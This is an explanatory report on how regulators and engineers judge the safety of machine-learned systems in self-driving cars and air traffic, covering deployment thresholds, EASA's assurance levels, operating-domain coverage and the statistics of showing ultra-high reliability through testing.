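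The result depends heavily on which human drivers the system is compared with. The United Kingdom has one death per 192 million miles, which makes "as safe as a human" about 2.6 times as strict there as in the United States. Within Pennsylvania, the death rate on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest. An average also includes drunk drivers, so a car that matches it would be less safe than a sober driver. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) suggests that a developer could therefore compare its cars only with unimpaired drivers, and that it should count injuries as well as deaths.

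Aviation's targets for equipment, by contrast, set a fixed limit whatever the equipment replaces. At an average of 30 miles per hour, the American road death rate is about 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour of driving. A self-driving car that halved this rate would be a great success judged against human drivers, but its rate would still be twice the 10⁻⁷ per flight hour that the Concorde rules allowed for all aircraft system faults together. The two figures measure different things, since one aeroplane accident can kill hundreds of people, but they show how much more risk a regulator can accept when the existing record is poor.

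Air traffic control is already so safe that a learned tool would have to meet a very high standard just to match the existing record. Mid-air collisions are so rare that a tool could double or halve their rate and run for decades before anyone saw the difference in the accident figures. The case for judging by outcomes is therefore much stronger on the roads than in the air, except in flow management, where planners can measure delay every day.

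Even on the roads, a new system has no track record when its developer first decides whether to release it, so that decision rests on a forecast. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) commits the robotaxi company to reducing injuries and deaths, but bases each decision to deploy on a wider set of safety methods. After release, Waymo monitors whether the cars meet the measures it used to approve them.

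### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

The best-known numbers for early deployment date from 2017, when Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, modelled road deaths over several decades. The *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) lets users vary how widely automated cars spread, how they affect the amount people travel, how safe they are at first and later, and how far owners can upgrade them. *The Enemy of Good* then compared a policy of allowing sales once the cars were 10 percent safer than the average driver with policies of waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer.

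A RAND study compared releasing autonomous vehicles early with waiting until they are nearly perfect, across 500 possible futures. Over the long term, waiting saved no lives in any of them, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths. In the short term, early release saved more lives in nearly all conditions, according to passages quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the futures in detail.

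| | Early release | Release after waiting |
|---|---|---|
| On sale from | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Later safety | About 90% better by 2035 | Nearly perfect throughout |
| Cars drive 80% of US miles | After 40 years | After 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Very little of the gain comes from the cars' initial 10 percent safety advantage. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If automated cars had driven 1 percent of all miles and been 10 percent safer, they would have saved about 37 of those people. The large totals come from assuming that buyers take decades to replace their cars, so an early start matters, and that the cars improve mainly through widespread use. Kalra and Groves recognized that waiting would lead to few additional deaths if the cars could improve quickly without widespread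 use, but they thought such improvement implausible.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) cites a study that found 88 to 92 percent fewer insurance claims for Waymo's cars than for human drivers over 25.3 million miles. That distance is less than a thousandth of 1 percent of the roughly three trillion miles Americans drive each year. The study counted insurance claims rather than deaths, and Waymo drove in only a few cities. But if the figure is even roughly right for serious crashes, a developer can approach RAND's "nearly perfect" with a small fleet. That weakens the case for selling cars that are barely better than people and strengthens the case for spreading good ones quickly.

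The study is also limited as a guide to policy because it compares release dates only with one another, not with other ways of saving lives, such as lower speed limits. David Zipper (2026), writing for Bloomberg, is sceptical of people who conclude that regulations that slow robotaxis are in effect killing people. Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, though RAND states that he had no influence on the report. Kalra did not recommend release at 10 percent. She feared that a public backlash after one crash could halt the industry, and thought the right threshold probably lay between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

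### A rare case that defeated conventional software

Supporters of judging systems by their measured safety can also argue that hand-written software fails in rare situations too. The failure in British air traffic control on 28 August 2023 is a good example because investigators traced it almost line by line.

An airline filed a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly that complied with the international rules. EUROCONTROL's central system converted the plan to a European format, added extra waypoints (named positions along the route) and sent it to NATS, where a program called FPRSA-R had to extract the part of the route in UK airspace. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), the program found the entry point and then searched for the exit point. It rejected the first two candidates, which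 EUROCONTROL had added, because they were not in the airline's original plan. The third was Deauville in France, abbreviated DVL. The original plan also contained a DVL, but it was Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The program accepted the match, so its exit point came long before its entry point on the route.

The program treated this route as a critical error and disconnected itself, as designed, to keep corrupt data from reaching controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too, so both were down within about 20 seconds. The backup had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room, but ran the same software on the same hardware.

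Staff then had to enter flight data by hand, at about 60 plans an hour instead of the usual 700 to 800 at busy times. Controllers had four hours of stored data, but it grew less accurate as flights changed, and NATS began to restrict traffic after two and a half hours. At the worst point, NATS issued only 30 departure slots an hour for all UK airspace. Restarting the program did not help, because the messaging system still held the faulty plan at the front of its queue and resent it after each restart. NATS called the manufacturer more than four hours into the failure, and its engineers estimated that they found the remedy within half an hour.

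The failure disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 people, and the review panel put the total cost at about £75 million to £100 million. But NATS checked radar data and safety reports for that day and found no safety events resulting from the fault.

NATS had foreseen the problem of duplicate names, and its design document described logic to handle them, but the manufacturer left that logic out of the code. Testing missed the gap because the testers could not try every combination of conditions, and NATS found that at least six had to coincide. The program had processed more than 15 million flight plans since 2018 without meeting such a case. In July 2024 the panel added that the 2018 version had contained a separate check, which would have set the faulty plan aside for staff and carried on with the rest. The manufacturer dropped that check when it rewrote much of the program in 2021,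 and NATS did not know. Part of the record of 15 million plans therefore came from a version that would have kept running.

Written requirements, reviews and years of clean service did not prevent the NATS software from failing in a rare situation, so it would be unfair to reject learned systems just because they can fail in one too. But the conventional program had two advantages over a typical neural network. It contained an explicit check that stopped it when the route made no sense, whereas a network might have produced a plausible wrong route. Engineers could also find the missing logic afterwards and add it, which they could not do by looking for a missing weight in a network. Putting the same kind of check around a learned system would provide the first advantage but not the second.

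### Whether the tail is shrinking

Optimists also expect rare situations to become a smaller problem over time, partly because the cars keep driving more miles. Waymo reports, in a figure Jang cites, that its cars had driven 200 million miles without a human driver by February 2026. If every kind of surprise met over that distance were fixed, then by the formula for Koopman's heavy tail, about 86 percent of the risk would be gone from surprises that each occur once per 100 million miles, but only 18 percent from those that each occur once per billion miles.

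Developers hope that driving models that reason in language will cope with surprises no car has met. These models are built on a large network trained on text and images from far beyond driving. Such a model takes in camera images, writes a short description of the scene and a reason for acting, and then produces a path for the car. It might write that a worker has turned a hand-held stop sign round and that the car can go. Mattresses falling off lorries are rare in driving data, but people have often written about them, so the general training may fill the gap. This approach addresses Cummings's objection about missing information more directly than more miles of driving do.

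A driving network's written reason for its path is weak evidence of safety. The same network produces both the explanation and the path, and it can give a correct reason and still steer badly. Generating the explanation also takes time, which a car at motorway speed may not have. A fair test would run the network on unfamiliar scenes with and without the written reasoning, and compare the number of crashes instead of grading the explanations.

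Developers can use learned simulators to expose a driving system to rare events. They train a network on recorded drives to predict what the car's sensors would register next, then alter the scene by adding snow or an animal in the road. They can produce thousands of versions of an event that the fleet has met once or never. Suppose a simulator reproduces 90 percent of surprises, weighted by frequency, well enough for developers to prepare the car for them. A car that used to meet an unhandled surprise every 100,000 miles would then meet one every million. But nobody could measure the remaining 10 percent inside the simulator, because it consists of the events the simulator gets wrong or leaves out. The interpolation argument also applies to the simulator, because it too learned from data with few rare events.

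Someone who judges by outcomes doesn't need to settle how well either technique works in principle. A developer's simulator score for its own car predicts how safe the car will be. Crashes and insurance claims from real driving will show whether that prediction was right, at least for events that happen often enough to count.

### What an average leaves out

Koopman and Widen accept that positive risk balance is necessary but deny that it is enough. They cite an example in which automated cars kill 1,000 fewer occupants and 100 more pedestrians. The cars save 900 lives overall, but people who never chose to ride in them bear more risk. A regulator can require that risk fall, or at least not rise, for each group, and a 2020 European Commission report on ethics recommended that no category of road user face more risk. Evidence for each group takes longer to gather. If pedestrians make up a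 sixth of road deaths, a developer needs about six times the mileage to observe as many pedestrian deaths as deaths overall.

An average can also include safety gains that the automation did not produce. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars that have 10 percent fewer deaths than the general fleet only because of automatic emergency braking, and that would be safer with a person driving. The right comparison is with human drivers in similarly equipped cars. The insurance study that Jang cites came closer to this comparison by using newer cars with driver-assistance features as a second benchmark, and the reductions were almost as large, at 86 and 90 percent.

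A more serious objection is that every car in a fleet runs the same software, so one error can occur everywhere at once. Koopman and Widen mention a defective update, or a power cut that puts the traffic lights out across a city. Suppose each car in a fleet of 10,000 has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious crash each year. The fleet will have about ten crashes a year, and its record will soon show this. Suppose a second fleet crashes only when a shared fault appears, which has a 1 percent chance of happening in any year and causes 1,000 crashes. This fleet also averages ten crashes a year, but it has a 90 percent chance of going ten years without one, and anyone judging it by that record would think it perfectly safe.

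Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* argues that one update can also correct thousands of cars, whereas a person who passes a stopped school bus may never learn. This helps with errors that show up a few at a time, but less with a fault that harms many people before engineers can withdraw the update. Developers therefore have good reason to release each update to a few cars first. Jang treats every software release as a sudden change in risk, so updates also weaken the safety record as evidence. The failed NATS backup shows that systems without machine learning can have shared faults too, but that fault stopped the service, while the same kind of fault in a moving car could kill.

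The public may also want machines to be much safer than people. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 study by Liu and colleagues, which found that people might tolerate self-driving cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept them only at a hundred times as safe. If cars five times as safe did all the driving in the United States, they would prevent about 31,000 of the 39,000 annual road deaths. Cars a hundred times as safe would prevent about 7,400 more. Each year that people kept driving while waiting for the safer cars would therefore lead to as many avoidable deaths as the extra safety could prevent in about four years.

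People can reasonably ask for more than a good average without asking for a hundredfold improvement. A driver with a clean thirty-year record who rolls through a stop sign and kills a child is still negligent, and Koopman and Widen want the same standard of care for computer drivers. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) notes that some safety engineers also require developers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Under that rule, a company that knew its cars misjudged school buses would have to fix the fault if it could at reasonable cost, even if its cars were already much safer than human drivers.

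## The case for confining learned systems to bounded functions

Aviation regulators and many aerospace engineers accept that a learned system may fail in rare situations, so they limit what depends on it. Regulators are willing to approve a learned part if its function is narrow, its developer has stated the operating domain, and a mistake can do little harm. One of EASA's worked examples is a tool that suggests a radio frequency to a pilot. The pilot can compare the suggestion with a chart or with the controller's instruction, and a wrong frequency usually causes a delay of only a few seconds, so nobody has to show that the tool is right in every situation.

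In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) argues that the amount of assurance should depend on the safety risk and on how far people rely on the system. If somebody independently checks everything a learned tool produces, the tool may not need qualification. If people use its output in safety-related work without checking it, the developer should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

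### The European levels

EASA sorts learned systems by authority, meaning how much they decide and how closely a person supervises them. The table combines EASA's four levels with the finer divisions that Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, describes in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

| Level | EASA's name | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Non-decisional information automation | The system gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision |
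| 1A, 1B | Augmentation and assistance | A person decides, with help in gathering information (1A) or in reaching the decision (1B) |
| 2A, 2B | Cooperation and collaboration | The system takes some decisions or actions automatically, and a person oversees it |
| 3A | Advanced automation | The system decides, and a person can override it |
| 3B | Advanced automation | The system decides, and nobody can override it |

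EASA adjusts its requirements to the possible harm as well as the system's level, because a high level does not necessarily mean a high risk. A Level 1 display that shows crossing traffic in the wrong place could contribute to a collision, while a Level 3 system that steers a small drone over an empty field might endanger nobody.

In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, EASA partly applies its guidance to real and imagined products. The air traffic examples include a model that predicts how fast aircraft climb and descend, and a tool for spacing arrivals at a runway. A better climb forecast can improve the software that flags possible conflicts, but the controller still keeps the aircraft apart.

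### Where the European rules stand

EASA had not adopted any of its planned AI rules by September 2026. Issue 02, which developers have had since March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2, and EASA describes it as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance. EASA can still refer to it when certifying a particular product. In its AI Roadmap 2.0 of May 2023, EASA reported that it was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for one design.

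EASA published the first proposed rules for comment on 10 November 2025, as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The draft, a response to the European Union's AI Act, sets general specifications for the assurance, human factors and ethics of Level 1 and Level 2 systems. It would require developers to define an operating domain, show that their data represent it, and monitor systems in use for falling performance. EASA told Halldale that it would at first limit how critical a learned system's function may be. EASA also rules out learning during operation in certified environments, so developers have to retrain a system offline and put each update through a controlled change process.

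Comments on the draft closed in March 2026, and six months later EASA had not yet published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that EASA planned it for 2026, but it had not appeared when AVweb wrote in September. The second proposal matters most for air traffic control, because the regulations EASA lists for amendment include those on air traffic services, their ground equipment and controller licensing.

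EASA (2026) released the newest document, Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, on 3 June and opened it for comment until 12 August. It extends the guidance to Level 3, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works from explicit logic and knowledge.

Reinforcement learning needs separate treatment because the developer has no fixed set of examples to inspect before training. The policy's own actions determine which situations arise in the simulator, and those situations change as it learns. For example, a policy that learns early to turn away from traffic will have few close encounters afterwards. A reviewer therefore has to examine the simulator, the reward and the situations the policy encountered, rather than starting from a stored dataset as in supervised learning. Issue 03 of the concept paper is still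 a proposal, and even the final version would not be a rule.

### The W-shaped process

Learning assurance is meant to compensate for neural networks' lack of traceability. Engineers usually draw the development of ordinary software as a V, running down from requirements to code and back up through tests. EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software, turned the V into a W by adding steps for data and training. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) explains the process and applies it to a camera system that detects other aircraft.

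1. The team writes requirements for the learned part, such as the distance at which it must detect a light aircraft and the weather it must work in. A reviewer can trace these to the needs of the aircraft in the ordinary way.
2. The team collects and labels images and divides them into training, validation and test sets. This yields a record of where the images came from and which conditions they show. A reviewer who finds no aircraft photographed against snow has found a gap in the specification.
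3. Before training, the team chooses its measures of performance, the network designs it will try and the rule for picking among them. Having this plan on record makes it harder to choose a flattering measure afterwards.
4. The team trains the candidates, compares them on the validation set and keeps the best one.
5. The team runs that single model on the test set. The results are a score, an estimate of how well the model generalises and a list of failures, which go to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole system.
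6. Engineers convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, for instance by storing its weights with fewer digits.
7. They test the converted model on that computer for speed, memory use and accuracy, because the earlier score belongs to a model that will never fly.
8. An independent check establishes that the team used the data correctly throughout and that the data match the requirements. It should catch test images that found their way into training.

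Ordinary tests of the complete system against its requirements finish the process.

The fourth and fifth steps are easy to merge by mistake. Suppose a team runs 20 models on a test set of 10,000 images, and each has a true error rate of 1 percent. Their scores will vary by chance, and the best will show an error rate of about 0.8 percent on average. A team that reports only that score overstates its model's accuracy without falsifying anything. Cima and colleagues allow tests of several models, but only under careful control.

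Daedalean sells the kind of product that this process would help to approve, so its view that the process works is not independent. The report also says it makes no promise about future certification. Its steps set out what a developer should examine, but for several of them nobody has settled what result is good enough.

Two open questions are whether the data represent the operating domain and how far a test score can be guaranteed to hold for new cases. EASA managed a two-year research project on both, called MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), which Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis carried out. According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the project also examined the robustness of models and learning algorithms. It assessed methods and tools on complex aviation examples and proposed a practical version of the W-shaped process.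 EASA used the first findings in Issue 02.

A generalisation guarantee limits how much worse a model can do on new cases than on the cases used to measure it. It covers only cases from the same source, so it is only as reliable as the evidence that the data represent real use. Cima and colleagues want a run-time monitor to check that inputs in service still resemble the data.

Representative data contain each condition in the proportion in which it occurs in service, while complete data contain every condition at least often enough to test. A single data set might not be both. Suppose a detector misses 0.5 percent of aircraft in clear air and 10 percent in haze, and haze is present 1 percent of the time. A representative test set gives a miss rate of about 0.6 percent, which nearly hides the detector's weakness in haze. A set with equal numbers of clear and hazy images gives 5.25 percent,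 which shows the weakness but badly overstates the average miss rate in service. A developer can avoid both errors by reporting the miss rate for each condition and weighting those rates by how often each condition occurs to get the average.

### Measuring coverage of an operating domain

Reporting each condition separately becomes difficult when conditions combine. The developer of a camera system that guides an aircraft towards a runway might describe the system's operating domain with ten parameters: distance from the runway, height, sideways offset, heading, pitch, roll, elevation of the sun, bearing of the sun, visibility and rainfall. If the developer divides the range of each into ten bands, there are $10^{10}$, or ten billion, combinations of bands.

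Ten million test images could reach at most a tenth of 1 percent of them. If tests fall at random and evenly over $N$ cells, the expected share of cells with at least one test after $n$ tests is

$$1 - e^{-n/N}.$$

Ten billion random tests would therefore reach about 63 percent of the cells, and reaching all of them would take roughly $N \ln N$ tests, or 230 billion. A simulator could instead visit every cell in order. At one second per test, that would take 317 years on one computer, or just under four months on a thousand. With an eleventh parameter, the thousand computers would need more than three years.

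The developer could cover only every pair of bands, such as low sun with heavy rain. There are just 4,500 pairs, and a single test covers 45 of them. But these tests could miss a failure that occurs only when low sun, heavy rain and a steep bank coincide, and Koopman expects many surprises to come from combinations of ordinary conditions.

EASA asks for a test set that covers the whole operating domain with the necessary completeness. Two years after MLEAP reported, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) write in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* that how to demonstrate this "remains undetermined". They mention an earlier project in which EASA and Collins Aerospace divided a domain into subspaces, but its example compared only mission pattern with operating environment, and the engineers judged the spread of the data by eye.

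Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center propose shrinking the grid before counting cells. A developer merges closely related parameters, uses physics to remove combinations that cannot occur or cannot matter, divides what remains into cells and lists the cells that no test covers. They tried this on VerticalCAS, an experimental collision avoidance system that tells a pilot to climb or descend. Its five inputs are the height difference between the two aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the time until they are closest and the previous instruction. The full grid has about 55.3 million cells ($100 \times 32 \times 32 \times 60 \times 9$).

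They first fixed the other aircraft's vertical speed and ignored the previous instruction, which left 192,000 cells. Next they removed cells in which the aircraft were too far apart in height to come into conflict. They counted a height difference under 100 feet as a conflict and assumed a vertical speed of at most 3,200 feet per minute. With $\tau$ seconds to go, the largest height difference that still matters is, in feet,

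$$h_{\max}(\tau) = \min\left(1500,\ 100 + \tfrac{3200}{60}\,\tau\right).$$

At ten seconds this is 633 feet, so they dropped cells with a larger gap. They also dropped cells in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically, which left 76,416 cells. Their existing data held 1.97 million recorded states but reached only 2,001 of these cells, or 2.6 percent. Before the last two reductions the data had reached 6,455 cells, so those reductions discarded more than two thirds of the cells it covered.

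The method thus shows how little a large data set may cover, and it gives the developer a list of 74,415 cells that a simulator can fill. The reduction is less secure than it looks, because most of it came from setting aside two inputs at the start, which cut the grid by a factor of 288. Real aircraft climb and descend towards each other, so an approved system would have to include those cells. That would bring the total to about 22 million, even with the later reductions unchanged.

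Testers who leave out aircraft that are moving apart also assume that the learned system won't bring them together. Suppose one aircraft is 400 feet below another and descending slowly, 20 seconds before they pass. It would pass safely if left alone, but a mistaken instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute could bring it within 100 feet of the other's altitude. Tests of a collision avoidance system should include such cases.

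Filling every cell would still not show that the system is safe, because a single test counts a cell as covered even if the system gave the wrong answer. Stefani and colleagues, who call their study a proof of concept, accept that coverage is necessary but not sufficient. Coverage also measures only how well a developer has tested the conditions chosen as parameters, and two camera images in the same cell can differ in many ways that no parameter describes. An approach in clear morning light belongs to the same cell whether the runway is empty or has a lorry parked on it, unless obstacles are a parameter.

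Some of the same researchers have also tried to draw the operating domain from recorded data instead of asking experts to define it. In the method of Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, each recorded state $x_i$ gives any new state $x$ a closeness score $\alpha_i(x)$ between 0 and 1, which fades with distance. The scores combine as

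$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \big(1 - \alpha_i(x)\big),$$

so two neighbours that each give a score of 0.6 together give 0.84. A new state belongs to the operating domain if its combined score reaches a threshold, which the developer sets using held-out records.

This shape follows the data more closely than the convex hull does. When Christensen and colleagues removed a region from the collision avoidance data, the hull wrongly accepted 55 percent of test points in that region. Their method accepted 4 percent, and about half a percent once they marked recorded states there as forbidden. But it also rejected many valid states. At a threshold meant to exclude a tenth of valid records, it accepted only 59 percent of the test points inside the vertical system's domain and 46 percent of those inside the horizontal system's. The test points were not weighted by how often aircraft meet them, so these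 figures are not rates of false alarms in flight, but they suggest that a domain drawn tightly around the data could leave a system unavailable in conditions it was built for.

A domain built from data also has few empty cells by construction, so a good coverage score is less impressive. A more serious limit, which Christensen and colleagues themselves acknowledge, is that the method finds where data are dense, not where operation is safe. If the records include a dangerous manoeuvre, the domain includes it too.

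### The American approach and the joint standard

The FAA's 2024 roadmap also favours confinement, but it relies more on gaining experience in stages and less on a scheme of levels. The FAA suggests starting with experimental aircraft, small drones and functions whose failure would have only minor effects, then moving to more critical functions as engineers learn which evidence is useful. On a small drone, it might accept assurance level D for a system whose failure could cause loss of control, though the same failure on an airliner would usually call for level A. The FAA doubts that one kind of evidence will suit every application, so it sets each project's requirements in a separate issue paper.

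The two regulators also differ on how people and machines should relate. EASA writes of "trustworthy AI" and of "teaming" between people and AI. The FAA avoids both ideas and insists that AI can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a copilot. Its concern is that people who think of the system as a colleague may expect it to fail as a colleague would, and may lose track of who is responsible for its mistakes. The FAA assigns that responsibility to the designer, or to whoever else the law names. EASA leaves room for shared authority at Level 2, so it will have to write rules for who is responsible when the system and the person disagree.

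The roadmap deals with aircraft and excludes AI for making better use of airspace. It is therefore of little help to American developers of flow-management tools, whereas EASA's framework is meant to cover air traffic services too.

Regulators in the United States and Europe expect industry to write the detailed standard, as it did with DO-178C for ordinary airborne software. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been preparing one, numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It was still in preparation when EASA published Issue 02 in March 2024, and EASA intended to use the MLEAP results in its contribution to the standard. An agreed standard would let developers know before starting a project which evidence a regulator is likely to accept. With special conditions and issue papers, regulators settle that question for one product at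 a time, which is slow and makes it hard to compare the safety of two products.

### Objections from both sides

People who doubt learned systems object that a developer can complete and document every step of the W and still not know how often the system will fail in service. The test score from the fifth step is usually a rate per image, and converting it to a rate per flight hour requires assumptions that may be wrong.

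Suppose a detector misses an aircraft in 1 percent of images, and the software around it raises an alert if it detects the aircraft in any of five consecutive images. If the misses are independent, the system misses one aircraft in ten billion. But if one aircraft in 10,000 has a shape or colour that the network never recognises, the detector misses that aircraft in all five images, and the system misses about one aircraft in 10,000, a million times as many. An average miss rate of 1 percent is compatible with either case.

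Regulators' acceptance of ordinary software without a failure rate only partly justifies doing the same for learned systems, because ordinary software has traceability and decades of service behind it, and learning assurance has neither yet. Confinement is a better justification, because it limits the effects of a failure and so raises the failure rate that regulators allow. For a failure with minor effects, the American limit is on the order of one in a thousand flight hours, which a developer can check in a few thousand hours of operation. The effects may not stay minor, however, if pilots or controllers come to rely on a tool that they are supposed to check.

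The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, opposes giving learned systems even limited authority. It told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers and that systems whose reasoning nobody can follow are unsuitable for safety-critical work. That position would rule out Level 2 as well as Level 3, and possibly many neural networks at Level 1.

People who judge systems by their measured safety can object that confinement gives up most of the benefit. Mitchell says that EASA expects to approve no Level 2 or 3A system before 2035 and no 3B system until 2050, though these dates are not a published commitment. If the systems were ready sooner, waiting that long would delay their benefits. EASA acknowledges that some AI applications could bring safety improvements that conventional methods cannot.

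How much benefit is lost by confining a learned system depends on the task. On the roads, a system that only advises leaves a drunk or tired driver in charge, so much of the hoped-for gain is lost. Automatic emergency braking is a bounded function that can still help, but it acts only in the last moments before a crash. In air traffic control, the possible gain is mostly in more capacity and less delay. Controllers who must check a tool at every step may not be able to handle many more aircraft, so confinement limits the gain there too. But a learned tool for flow management could reduce some of the delay while controllers continue to keep the aircraft apart.

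## Can testing show that a learned system is safe enough?

A failure that could destroy an airliner has to be a million times rarer than one with minor effects, so checking that it is takes a million times as many hours of testing. The calculation is the same for learned and hand-written systems because it depends only on the number of hours and failures.

### How many hours without a failure

Let a system fail at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance that it runs for $n$ hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda n}$. After a test with no failures, the tester can rule out any rate so high that a clean test would have been very unlikely. With a cut-off of 5 percent, the highest rate that remains satisfies

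$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a system's true failure rate were above the 95 percent upper bound, the chance of seeing no failures in testing would be at most 5 percent, according to *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). The probability that the true rate is below the bound also depends on what the tester knew beforehand, so it is not necessarily 95 percent.

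To show a failure rate of one per billion hours, a manufacturer would need about 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying day and night would take 34 years to log that many hours.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) did the same calculation for cars in *Driving to Safety*. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Waymo's 200 million miles show that a large fleet could now cover that distance.

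Avoiding any deaths over 275 million miles is harder than driving that far. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have three deaths on average over that distance. A fleet twice as safe would have only a 22 percent chance of having none, and even one ten times as safe would have at least one death about a quarter of the time. After one death, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the fleet needs 435 million miles in total. After two deaths it needs 578 million, and after three, 711 million.

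Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet must drive to measure its failure rate or to show that it is better than human drivers by a given amount. All the figures in the table use 95 percent confidence.

| Aim of the test | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
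| Measure a rate near the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The distances in the second row are long because small counts vary widely by chance. To measure a rate to within 20 percent, a tester needs about $(1.96/0.2)^2 = 96$ events, and at the human rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. The distances in the third row depend heavily on the size of the improvement. A car that is only 5 percent better would need 215 billion miles of testing instead of 11 billion, while a car with 80 percent fewer deaths would need about 580 million.

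A company can compare its cars' crash rate with that of human drivers long before it can compare death rates, but the human crash rate is less certain. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 60 percent of crashes and 25 percent of injuries may go unreported. The human death rate also changes, and has fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that the cars were safe before sale, and recommended pilot schemes and regulations that change as evidence arrives.

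### What a software update does to the evidence

These calculations assume that the system stays the same. Under the strict rule in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), tests support a claim about reliability only if they used the version of the software that the claim covers. If a fleet drives 20 million miles a month and receives a new version every two months, it drives at most 40 million miles on each version. Even with no deaths over that distance, the upper bound for each version is 7.5 deaths per 100 million miles, almost seven times the human rate.

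Discarding all evidence from older versions is too strict when most of the software is unchanged. Jang instead estimates a shared crash rate and an adjustment for each version, so data from old versions still informs the estimate for a new one. That is reasonable if a new version differs from the others about as much as past versions differed among themselves, but it offers little protection against an unusually bad update. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, made a similar point about bug fixes. There is no limit to the damage a bad fix can do, and the only way they saw to be confident that a fix had done none was to run the software for a long time afterwards. Retraining a neural network is a greater concern than a small patch to ordinary code because it can change every weight at once.

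### The impossibility arguments of 1993

Like Littlewood and Strigini, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli wrote about conventional software. Their paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considers a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times as strict as one in a billion per hour. A program that just meets this target fails once in 10 billion hours on average, so testers running 10,000 copies continuously would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

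Testing can still take impractically long even if testers fix each bug they find and project the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. In one, removing six bugs cut the chance of failure per input from 98 percent to less than a tenth of a percent. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of running. For the other five programs, finding the last bug that had to be removed to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

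Littlewood and Strigini found the same slowdown in tests of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. As in Koopman's heavy tail, each further improvement requires more testing than the one before.

They also worked out what a clean record says about the future. For an observer who knows nothing about the failure rate at the start, and who has seen $t_0$ hours without a failure, the chance of another $t$ hours without one is

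$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. Showing an even chance of a billion failure-free hours would first require observing a billion such hours.

A good development process adds only limited confidence that a system is safe enough. If a method has produced an ultra-reliable product in all of $n$ attempts, an observer who had no opinion about the method beforehand would put the chance of success next time at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes in a row, the chance that the eleventh product falls short is still one in twelve.

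Cheap computing has weakened one part of the case. Butler and Finelli noted that slow systems are easier to test if a computer can run through their inputs quickly. If a system receives one input an hour and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, reaching their target would take one computer about 32 years, but a thousand could now do it in 12 days. A flow-management tool that revises its plan hourly might be such a system. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that very long simulated tests had become feasible. But they argued that the main doubt is then whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that marks each output as right or wrong can be trusted.

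Some engineers conclude from this that failure probabilities for design errors are a dangerous distraction. Others conclude that regulators were right to approve software by its development process, since nobody can demonstrate those probabilities. Littlewood and Strigini rejected both conclusions. They thought that if the evidence supports only limited confidence before a system enters service, a regulator should be told so. Society could then refuse the system or openly accept a higher risk for its first years.

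### How much the prior evidence must contribute

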